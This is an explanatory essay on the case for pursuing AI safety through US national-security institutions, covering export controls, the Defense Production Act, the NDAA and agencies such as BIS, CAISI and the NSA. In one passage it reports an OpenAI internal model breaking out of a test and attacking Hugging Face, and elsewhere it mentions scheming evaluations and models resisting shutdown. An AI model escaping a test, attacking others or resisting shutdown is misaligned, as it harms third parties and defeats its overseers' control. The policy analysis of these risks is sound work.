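# The case for pursuing AI safety through US national-security institutions

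## What does the argument claim, and which institutions does it concern?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that act against their operators' intentions. Many people in the field think companies will not contain the worst risks on their own and that governments have to set rules. By autumn 2026 the US Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Several US policies that affect these models came from national-security institutions: the office that licenses exports of advanced chips, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the congressional committees that write the annual defense bill. Some people worried about severe AI risks took jobs in or near these institutions, or tailored their proposals to them.

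Defenders of the people who pursued AI safety through US national-security institutions say those people had little choice, because these institutions were the few channels that could turn AI safety concerns into binding policy. That claim is called "the leverage argument" here, though its holders do not use the name. No standard text sets out the full argument, so it has to be pieced together from parts stated by different people, including critics describing what they took others to be thinking.

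### The premises

1. Severe risks from advanced AI call for binding government action. Good evidence that the risks are small would refute this, and so would a record of companies keeping costly voluntary commitments with no law behind them.
2. Few channels in US policy had both legal force and support from both parties. Civilian safety laws that passed Congress with votes from both parties would refute this. A civilian bill that came close, and failed because the advocates who might have carried it were busy elsewhere, would at least weaken it.
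3. The national-security channels had both. This fails if the agencies mostly made requests that companies were free to refuse, or if one party's support disappeared once a measure began to cost American firms money.
4. Advocates could advance safety aims through those channels. To refute this, one would have to show that the resulting rules and tests did nothing about the harms that advocates fear most, above all loss of control over AI systems, and served only to hold back China or speed up military use.
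5. The gains exceeded the costs. Losses of credibility at home, neglect of other risks or damage to trust abroad could each be large enough to refute this. So could officials turning the same powers against safety.

The claim that channels were scarce could have been true in 2022, when the United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China, and false by 2026. The claim about downsides is harder to test because it compares what happened with what the same people would have achieved by other means, which nobody can observe.

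### Who has stated them

Helen Toner comes closest to explaining why the channels were few. In September 2025 she was interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose analysis influenced the chip controls. She told the podcast host Wiblin that in recent years "one of the few things people could agree on was essentially 'China bad'". A proposal that would hurt China could therefore win support from people with no clear position on its goals or on how to tell whether it was working. Toner was describing Washington rather than defending a strategy, and her remark weakens the leverage argument about as much as it supports it. Such agreement can get a rule adopted, but if the supporters never settled what the rule was for, they have no commitment to keep it focused on safety when they revise it.

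Opposition, like support, came from both parties. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* describes House members Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, jointly urging the Commerce Department to go ahead with a framework for AI exports. It also describes the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, opposing strict controls.

The clearest account of the argument as it applies to Republicans comes from a critic, Anton Leicht. In his early 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he asks why so many people were predicting that security agencies would take over AI, and suggests that safety advocates had a motive to predict it. He expected "very little Republican appetite to regulate a commercial technology" and possibly much more appetite to make a strategic technology safe and reliable, so advocates might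 win Republican support by appealing to security. Leicht is guessing at their motives and quotes no advocate who confirms his guess.

Soon after the November 2024 election, however, some advocates in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with close ties to AI safety, made similar arguments. They predicted that national security, followed by economic interests, would dominate any federal regulation of AI for the next four years. They advised safety organisations to look for proposals that served both AI safety and national security, and not to back measures that openly conflicted with US interests. One of their examples was closer monitoring of the chip supply chain, which would reduce smuggling to China and build the government's capacity to oversee AI. They thought treaties devoted purely to AI safety had little chance under Trump, and that the Defense Department, which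 has far more money than Commerce, might eventually become an ally.

*Making a conservative case for alignment* is a first-hand account of trying this approach over months of pitching to Republican lawmakers before the same election. The advocates were representing a field in which, by its own survey, fewer than 2% of respondents called themselves conservative. Their impression was that the lawmakers were receptive to a public and private effort, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. However, this was a proposal for research, which would not impose binding requirements on anyone.

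*Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes the fullest first-hand case that security policy can serve safety. It replies to the writer Zilan Qian, who had objected to calling chip controls a safety measure. It argues that existential risk grows as powerful AI spreads to more hands, and that export controls reduce this risk by slowing the spread. The essay concedes that the controls create winners and losers, that many supporters care about beating China and not about safety, and that Chinese researchers have no reason to welcome them. It still prefers containing China while talking to it over containment alone, and containment alone over talks that require giving up containment. It compares the situation to nuclear weapons, where limiting the number of owners is worth some loss of goodwill.

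That ranking is a judgement, and the essay gives no measurements to support it. The two steps also leave a gap, because they address how many actors have dangerous AI but do little about accidents among those who already have it. In the summer of 2026, Anton Leicht observed in *Locked Down* that the worst visible risks were coming from the most safety-conscious places, including OpenAI, whose internal model had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A licence requirement on chips for China does not address that kind of event. The case for chip controls is fairly strong for someone who thinks proliferation is the main danger, but someone who mostly fears loss of control inside an American laboratory needs a different measure from the same institutions.

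An older rationale depends only on the expectation that security officials will matter, so it holds even if civilian channels are open. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains why the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET. The funder thought security policymakers were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could worsen an arms race. It expected demands for government action to grow, and wanted the people who would answer them to have good advice. One of its reservations was that CSET might draw regulators' attention to AI too early, which is nearly the opposite of seeking binding rules.

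Leung and Baum (2018), in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, had already debated whether officials would take the advice, before an effective altruism audience. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, favoured engagement. He said officials had already heard of runaway AI from the headlines, so advocates would not be introducing the idea, and a warning against unintended harm was safe to spread. He liked to start from nuclear weapons, where nobody wants unpredictable software and people are used to thinking about rare disasters. Jade Leung, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was much more cautious. She thought the security agencies were more competent than people assumed, and she knew of many cases where they had sought military advantage but none where they had absorbed a message about long-term risk.

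Some later evidence favours Baum. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, Jake Sullivan, National Security Advisor from 2021 to 2025, sorts AI's risks and opportunities into four categories, one of them existential. But he gave the interview after leaving office, and the terms one former official uses are weak evidence about what agencies do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a concern closer to Leung's, that arms-race talk from AI companies and safety groups lowers the standard of safety that societies demand.

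People can support involving the security agencies without supporting binding rules. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, a proponent of a large public effort to evaluate AI for national-security dangers describes an approach that works "without relying on preventive mandates". His model is the government's response to the discovery of nuclear fission, when it tried to stay at the front of the research and did not ban it.

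### The institutions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Usually, a company that wants to ship a listed item to a listed destination applies for a licence, which the bureau may refuse. BIS matters to AI because developers need compute, the processing power used to train and run their models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, the bureau's AI work had centred on chips and the machines that make them until that month, when Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to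 a particular frontier model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to make biological weapons. Tests done before a model's release are called pre-deployment evaluations. The center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and has voluntary agreements with the leading developers. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Although it is a civilian body, it belongs on this list because the dangers it looks for are largely national-security ones.

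The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified and military networks. It is part of the Defense Department, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. Its AI Security Center works with companies to protect their technology and with CAISI on evaluations. An executive order of June 2026 made the director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations.

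The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, influences AI mainly by buying it, funding research and setting rules for its own forces, including the directive on autonomous weapons. It does not regulate AI companies in general, so its influence over them comes largely through contracts. Its leaders' priorities can also conflict with those of safety advocates. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

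The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for over half a century, so members try to attach other measures to it, including ones on AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, explained why in Axios' *What's inside the Senate NDAA for tech* (2024): "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI." Not all of these additions survive. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) found few AI provisions in the final text five months later, after a planned package of AI measures had collapsed. Mike Rogers, a House Republican with a say over the bill, told the Washington Examiner in a later dispute that additions normally need agreement from the leaders of the committees responsible for the subject.

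### Securitization

Scholars of international relations call moving an issue into the hands of such institutions "securitization". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, securitization begins when someone with standing to speak presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, such as a state or a way of life, and asks for emergency measures outside the ordinary rules of politics. This attempt, which they call a securitizing move, succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it. They did not ask whether the threat was real, and they generally preferred to bring issues back into normal politics.

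Writers on AI use "securitization" more loosely. Leicht treats it as a spectrum, and counts AI as more securitized whenever control over its development or use passes from civilian and commercial circles to the national-security world. For him, a routine licence decision on a shipment of chips is securitization to some degree, but it would hardly count under the stricter meaning because it is not an emergency measure. He warns that securitization has several drawbacks, including weaker democratic oversight. "AI security" means protection against hostile use, theft or sabotage of AI. Since 2025, US officials have often used this term where they once said "AI safety", though it fits poorly when an AI system misbehaves with no enemy involved.

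### Arguments, agencies and law

People debating this strategy often fail to distinguish between making security arguments, working inside security agencies, and relying on security law. A person can do any one of these without the others.

Making security arguments is a form of persuasion. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, for example, tries to sell alignment research to an administration that had turned away from the language of safety. The same pitch could support a civilian law or a research grant. Working inside an agency gives a person access, and perhaps influence over how officials carry out a policy, but an analyst at the Pentagon has no authority over a private laboratory. Relying on security law means using a specific power to change what companies or states do. The official who uses it may be a civilian, as at BIS.

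The leverage argument is about binding policy, so it depends on what the law allows. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten powers that the government already held and might use on AI for security reasons. It found that research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls were already in use, with more use likely. Most of the stronger domestic powers, such as the president's authority to require companies to supply goods for national defense, looked unlikely to be used without a sharp rise in security concerns. The review selected powers that might be used for security reasons, so it cannot show that civilian powers were lacking.

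Events in 2026 made it harder to tell legal authority from informal pressure. In Leicht's account, officials told AI developers that they wanted a say in security decisions, though they had no clear legal authority to insist, and the developers went along partly for fear of something worse. LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised one intervention against an AI company for relying on improvised and possibly unlawful uses of powers not designed for frontier AI. Such pressure can change what a company does, but no one outside the administration can enforce it, and the next officials can drop it. LawAI preferred a civilian remedy, a frontier AI safety bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had negotiated in the House.

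## What legal powers did these agencies hold over AI?

In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release, Fischer and colleagues published a review of ten powers they thought the US government could use over AI. They considered only powers that existed under current law and acted directly on people and companies in the United States, which excluded wartime authority and new legislation. They ranked the "born secret" doctrine last, just below the Defense Production Act and antitrust enforcement. This doctrine treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone produces it.

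Parts of the catalogue soon went out of date. In 2021 the strictest US controls on AI-relevant chips applied to field-programmable gate arrays, which customers can reconfigure after purchase. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which developers train most large models, faced only minimal controls, but they became the main target in October 2022. The Commerce Department had asked in November 2018 for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, of which AI had the longest entry. Many of the 245 replies were hostile. By early 2020 the department had announced a new control on one kind of AI software, for analysing geospatial imagery.

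Fischer and colleagues also sorted the powers by the goals officials might use them for: strengthening American industry, weakening a rival's industry, getting technology for the government's own security uses, limiting a rival's security use of such technology, and learning who was researching what. The list does not include preventing accidents with American AI systems. That is partly because the review focused on national security, but Congress had also written most of the underlying statutes with similar aims.

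### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for most of what BIS does. Congress passed it as part of that year's defense authorization act, and it has no expiry date. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, in which advanced AI chips have their own entry. A separate set of rules determines which destinations, buyers and uses require a licence for each item.

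BIS also publishes a review policy, which tells officials how to approach an application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case" review they have no default answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) projected that relaxing the policy for some chips would lead to about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

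Several other tools extend the system:

- The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items, often including quite ordinary ones. By 2021 it included Huawei, China's national supercomputing centers and AI companies that helped the Chinese government monitor Uyghurs.
- The foreign direct product rule applies US law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so controls on shipments from American soil alone would miss much of the trade.
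- The deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It can therefore affect whom an American laboratory lets into a project, although it exempts permanent residents.
- An "is informed" letter tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence, with no published rule. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips, weeks before the public controls, and another in April 2025 about the H20, which it had designed to stay under the limits.

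These rules generally do not cover published technology and software, so they largely do not apply to a developer who posts a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips from an American seller, at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

The seller first checks the chip against the control list. BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. That is above the main control threshold of 4,800, and China is a restricted destination, so the seller needs a licence to export it there.

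Until January 2026, BIS would have reviewed an application for this chip under a presumption of denial. Under a rule issued that month, BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the score limit, at about 36,000.

The seller then has to supply nine sets of certifications and supporting facts. It must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and that the processing power of all such chips exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. The buyer may not transfer the weights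 of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. An application without the certification, or a commitment to provide it before export, is again subject to the presumption of denial.

BIS decides on applications with other agencies. A 1995 executive order lets the Defense, State and Energy departments review them, and disagreements can go up through interagency committees to the president. Under the standard, a seller who meets every condition is entitled to a review, but officials have wide discretion to refuse the application. The seller can appeal within Commerce, but the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

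If the agencies approve, the chips have to pass through the United States, because the relaxed policy covers only exports from US territory. A laboratory there must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. A direct shipment from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. A law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026) describes the accompanying 25% tariff on imports of such chips not meant for American use, which in practice gives the government a share of the sale. Oddly, the presumption of denial would also apply if the Shanghai company wanted the same chips for a data center in Malaysia, because its headquarters are in China.

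Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary can fine a seller that ships without a licence or lies in its application. The maximum civil fine for each violation is $300,000, which BIS adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On this $30 million order, it would be $60 million. Commerce must first give the company notice and a chance of a hearing. It can also revoke licences and bar the company from exporting. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. LegiList's *S 4883* (2026) summarises a Senate bill, introduced in June 2026, that would raise the civil limit of twice the transaction's value to four times.

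Enforcement is harder against a foreign buyer. BIS agents can issue subpoenas, seize goods and make arrests in the United States, but in Shanghai they depend largely on Chinese cooperation. BIS's main sanction against a foreign company is the Entity List, which cuts off future supplies but does not recover chips the company already has.

The licence certifications cover diversion, military use and the supply of chips to American customers. None covers whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous behaviour or can keep control of them. Safety advocates who support these controls are therefore relying on the quantity of compute that BIS withholds.

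### Emergency powers and investment review

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare a national emergency over a largely foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have used it mostly for sanctions. It was also the legal basis for civilian export controls from 2001 until 2018, because Congress had let the older export law expire.

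President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for AI in August 2023, when he ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology. The resulting Treasury rules took effect in January 2025. Among other things, they barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A related proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. These duties would have applied to companies in the United States only because they served foreign customers. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

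The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block or reverse them. Obama and Trump stopped several semiconductor deals this way, including a Chinese-backed bid for the American chipmaker Lattice.

A 2018 law extended the review to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology. The committee can now review an investment that gives a foreign investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer on the board, or a say in important decisions. The definition of critical technology depends partly on the export-control lists, so when BIS lists a new technology, it can also subject more companies to investment review. Fischer and colleagues noted that American companies lose access to some foreign capital as a result.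 For AI safety, the greater limitation is that the committee can act only when a foreign investor is involved.

### The Defense Production Act and the reporting rule

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no such foreign trigger. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise federal contracts that national defense requires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains other powers, including one for voluntary agreements with industry. President Trump used that power in June 2026 to deal with bottlenecks in munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

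Fischer and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine" why the government would apply Titles I and III of the Defense Production Act to AI software. They thought the government might use them to direct the design and production of specialised chips, or to claim priority in private data centers. They also considered Title VII's volunteer reserve of industry executives, but did not discuss the power to demand information from companies about the industrial base, which Biden used two and a half years later.

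Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very capable general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model weights from theft, and the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

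For scale, 100,000 H200 chips running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had been trained with that much computation when Biden signed the order, so the rule targeted the next generation of models.

Commerce began using the authority in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. The rule would have given officials notice of large training runs at American companies, which chip controls could not do. However, it only required companies to report, and did not allow Commerce to delay a training run or forbid a release. The statutory penalty for willfully refusing to provide information was a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, which was much lighter than the penalties for export violations. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure wartime supplies,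 not for ongoing oversight of commercial software, and no court settled the question.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finalized the proposed rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The statute did not change, so a later president could try to use it to collect the reports again.

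The Defense Production Act is less secure than the 2018 export law, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), that December's defense authorization act extended the powers to 30 September 2026. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contained a further extension, which probably became law with the stopgap funding act of September. A few sections never expire, including those on investment review and voluntary agreements. The power to demand information does expire, so the reporting rule would have lost its legal basis for several weeks in autumn 2025 even if Trump had kept it.

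### Military contracts and civilian agencies

The Defense Department can impose conditions on what it buys. A contract for an AI model might require security measures, particular tests or access for government evaluators, and the supplier must comply or risk losing the work. But a company can turn the contract down, and its terms normally cover only the product the department is buying. The department's bargaining power also varies by market. Horizon calls the department the dominant buyer of military technology, while Fischer and colleagues put its share of chip purchases below 1%, too little to set the industry's priorities.

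The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest reach over AI companies of any civilian body. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a developer that lied to customers about its safety testing could face an investigation and a binding order. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms developed with improperly used photos. The FTC can also order companies to file reports about their business without first accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies to report on their investments and partnerships.

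The FTC's reporting power weakens the claim that only security law could make AI companies disclose information, but it would not easily replace the Defense Production Act rule. The agency's expertise and mission concern consumers and competition, and it has no general power to license models before release. Fischer and colleagues also found that law and tradition strongly restrict the use of its antitrust powers for national security.

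Some civilian regulators have stronger powers over particular products. The Food and Drug Administration can keep many AI medical devices off the market until it reviews them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls of cars with unsafe driving software. Neither agency has authority over a general-purpose model as such.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, writes standards and conducts measurements. Companies may ignore the AI risk management framework it published in January 2023, and they may decline CAISI's tests. Moving this work to a security agency does not by itself make it compulsory. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA director designates models, and developers share them through a voluntary framework. The order also assigns binding cyber directives to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security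 Agency, but these bind civilian federal agencies, not AI companies.

### Which powers last, and which reach American developers

| Power | What it can compel | Could the next president drop its AI rules alone? | Does it reach an American developer with no foreign customer, investor or staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Licences for exports, including some releases of technology to foreign nationals | Yes, where the rules are regulations | No |
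| Emergency economic powers | An end to certain dealings with foreigners | Yes, where they rest on an order | No |
| Foreign-investment review | Changes to a deal, or its cancellation | Partly; the review itself is in statute | No |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; information | Yes | Yes |
| Military contracts | Whatever the supplier has agreed to | Largely, by changing terms or ending contracts | Yes, if it wants the contract |
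| Federal Trade Commission | Reports; an end to unfair or deceptive practices | Not the statute; enforcement priorities can change | Yes |
| NIST and CAISI | Nothing | Yes | Only if it agrees |

A president cannot repeal the Export Control Reform Act, but the chip thresholds, the list of restricted destinations and the review policy are mostly regulations, which the Act lets BIS change without first asking for public comment. This freedom let the Biden administration impose controls quickly and the Trump administration loosen them just as quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, it essentially put into law what Trump had announced on social media the month before.

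The Act's purpose also does little to keep a safety rationale in place. Officials cited national security when they restricted advanced chips, and in 2026 they cited it again as a reason to allow some sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Both positions fit the Act because it gives the executive branch room to decide which kind of advantage matters more.

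Most of the strong powers over work inside the United States apply only when there is a foreign connection. A California laboratory with American staff and investors needs no export licence to train a model on chips it already owns and use it only inside the company, and the investment committee has nothing to review. Even Commerce's June 2026 restriction on a frontier model depended on foreigners having access to it. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make the laboratory answer questions, but only if a president chose to ask and Congress had kept the Act in force. After January 2025, no standing rule under that Act required the laboratory to report a large training run to the government, even though a model might well first escape its operators' control during internal use.

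## Why do AI measures travel in the annual defense bill, and what has survived there?

A standing duty on American laboratories to report or control dangerous models would probably require a new federal statute, and Congress passes few statutes on AI. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page legislative draft. If filed as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They broke it up instead. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

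The NDAA reaches the floor every year and authorizes military pay rises, so members of both parties usually want some version of it to pass. A proposal that would never get floor time on its own can become law as a few paragraphs of a bill that members support for other reasons.

### How a measure gets in, and how it falls out

The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a version of the bill. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports that the House committee finished its work in June 2026 in one 14-hour session, in which members debated more than 900 amendments. That averages less than a minute per amendment. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, however, counts only about 70 member amendments, plus several packages. The Senate committee met behind closed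 doors for a week. It released its text some days after approving it (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*).

Members propose more amendments on the floor, where leaders again bundle the uncontroversial ones. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists one such package from July 2026, which the House adopted by voice vote. In the Senate, the senators managing the bill collect agreed additions in a "manager's amendment".

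Leaders of the two committees then negotiate a single text, mostly in private. In 2025 they released the bill on a Sunday night in December, and the House passed it later that week. It was 3,086 pages long, according to The Fiscal Times' *Defense Spending Tops $900 Billion in Compromise 2026 NDAA* (2025). At that stage members generally vote on the whole bill and cannot remove individual provisions.

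Before then, opponents can get a measure removed without a recorded vote, even if its sponsor got it into the bill without a hearing. The committee chairs who must agree to export controls include those of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. The White House usually lobbies for last changes while the chambers are reconciling their versions, and companies lobby too. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* describes more than three dozen trade associations asking negotiators to drop a limit on share buybacks that only the Senate's version contained.

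In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Austin Carson describes spending three years on one AI provision. Carson, who runs the Washington nonprofit SeedAI, wanted the military to study the risks of several language models interacting inside a decision-support system under attack. He first wrote the provision for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It almost passed, with help from Representative Ro Khanna, but DARPA did not want Congress choosing its research topics. Carson then directed the provision to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office instead, and it passed. He advises asking for something narrow enough for an agency to carry out, which he calls a "rifle shot".

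The law required a report, so months passed before anyone had to do anything else. Carson later learned that DARPA had started a program on the subject anyway, and he credits the years of pressure. He may be right, but DARPA had not told him about the program, and its staff could have had the idea independently. His provision also imposed no costs on companies. He contrasts it with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fought because it directly affected their business.

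### What became law

The record starts in August 2018, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 defense act. The commission was a temporary body of 15 members that could only make recommendations. Congress told it to look mainly at American competitiveness, but also at ethics and the risks of military AI, including escalation. The same act contained the Export Control Reform Act, a general export law that has mattered more for AI than anything else Congress has passed in a defense bill.

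The National AI Initiative Act followed as Division E of the fiscal 2021 act. It set up a coordinating office in the White House and an advisory committee, and authorized a network of research institutes. Section 5301 required NIST to write the voluntary risk management framework that it published in January 2023. President Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI, including the renaming of military bases, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The override also enacted the AI provisions, which had drawn hardly any public argument, making them a strong example of how the defense bill can carry other measures into law.

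The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly three times as many AI measures as the thin fiscal 2025 act, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). Advocates had noticed the opportunity. In *Beyond Export Controls*, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited more than 30 AI provisions across the two chambers' drafts when it announced a new program on defense and intelligence.

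The fullest safety reading of the fiscal 2026 act is Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act with High Potential* (2025). Apollo tests AI models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its operators did not give it, and it hoped that the Pentagon would adopt such tests. Its reading was preliminary and it had an interest in the outcome, but its descriptions of the main sections are specific:

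- Section 1535 sets up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Defense Department. The committee has to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any now in existence, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also identify safeguards for human decision-making and consider whether people could still override such a system.
- Section 1533 creates a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write a standard method for assessing the models the department uses, plus guidelines for models it might buy.
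- Section 6601 directs the head of the NSA to look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems, above all to theft or sabotage by foreign states.
- Section 6603 tells the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards that rise with the risk, including benchmarks for trustworthiness.

Section 1535 comes closest to addressing what safety advocates fear most. In it, Congress orders the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence and for keeping the ability to override it, which would have been surprising a few years earlier. However, the committee deals with the department's own adoption and use of AI, so a laboratory whose model resists shutdown in an internal test has no obligation to it. The officials who carry out the section also answer to a secretary who has told them to worry more about moving slowly than about imperfect alignment.

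| Enacted measure | Who has to act | Effect on a company that develops frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on AI (fiscal 2019) | A temporary commission | None |
| Export Control Reform Act (fiscal 2019) | Commerce, then exporters | Binding, but only on exports and releases to foreigners |
| National AI Initiative Act (fiscal 2021) | White House, NIST, research agencies | None; the NIST framework is voluntary |
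| Sections 1533 and 1535 (fiscal 2026) | Defense Department | Indirect, if the company wants to sell to the department |
| Sections 6601 and 6603 (fiscal 2026) | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Indirect, through purchasing and advice |
| Section 1513 (fiscal 2026) | Defense Department | Potentially binding on suppliers, once the standards are in contracts |

Section 1513, on physical and cyber security for AI, probably has the most practical force of the fiscal 2026 provisions in the table, because the department can refuse to buy from a company that ignores its standards. None of the fiscal 2026 sections that Apollo singled out requires a developer to test a model before public release or to report an accident during training.

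The drafts for fiscal 2027 have a similar emphasis. The House bill would set up a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill lists a statutory version of the department's review process for autonomous weapons. The statute would be a gain for anyone worried about military accidents, since a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The House committee also wanted a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, and the Senate committee wanted AI agents in use across the department "at scale and speed".

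Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the legislation. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so an exemption could make it easier for them to coordinate on safety, though it would not require them to.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

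Measures that cost companies money have had a harder time. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to give American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced AI chips. The Senate included the measure in the defense bill it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The measure had bipartisan support.

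Nvidia led the lobbying against the measure, with the White House's backing. Banks later said that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the measure was missing from the final text in December, so no member had to vote against it. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* treats the meeting as the turning point, which fits the order of events but is hard to prove because the negotiation was private.

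A weaker version of the idea returned within weeks in the January 2026 rule, which requires that H200 exports not delay American orders. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) claims that this rule incorporates the core principles of his act, but BIS could drop the requirement without congressional approval.

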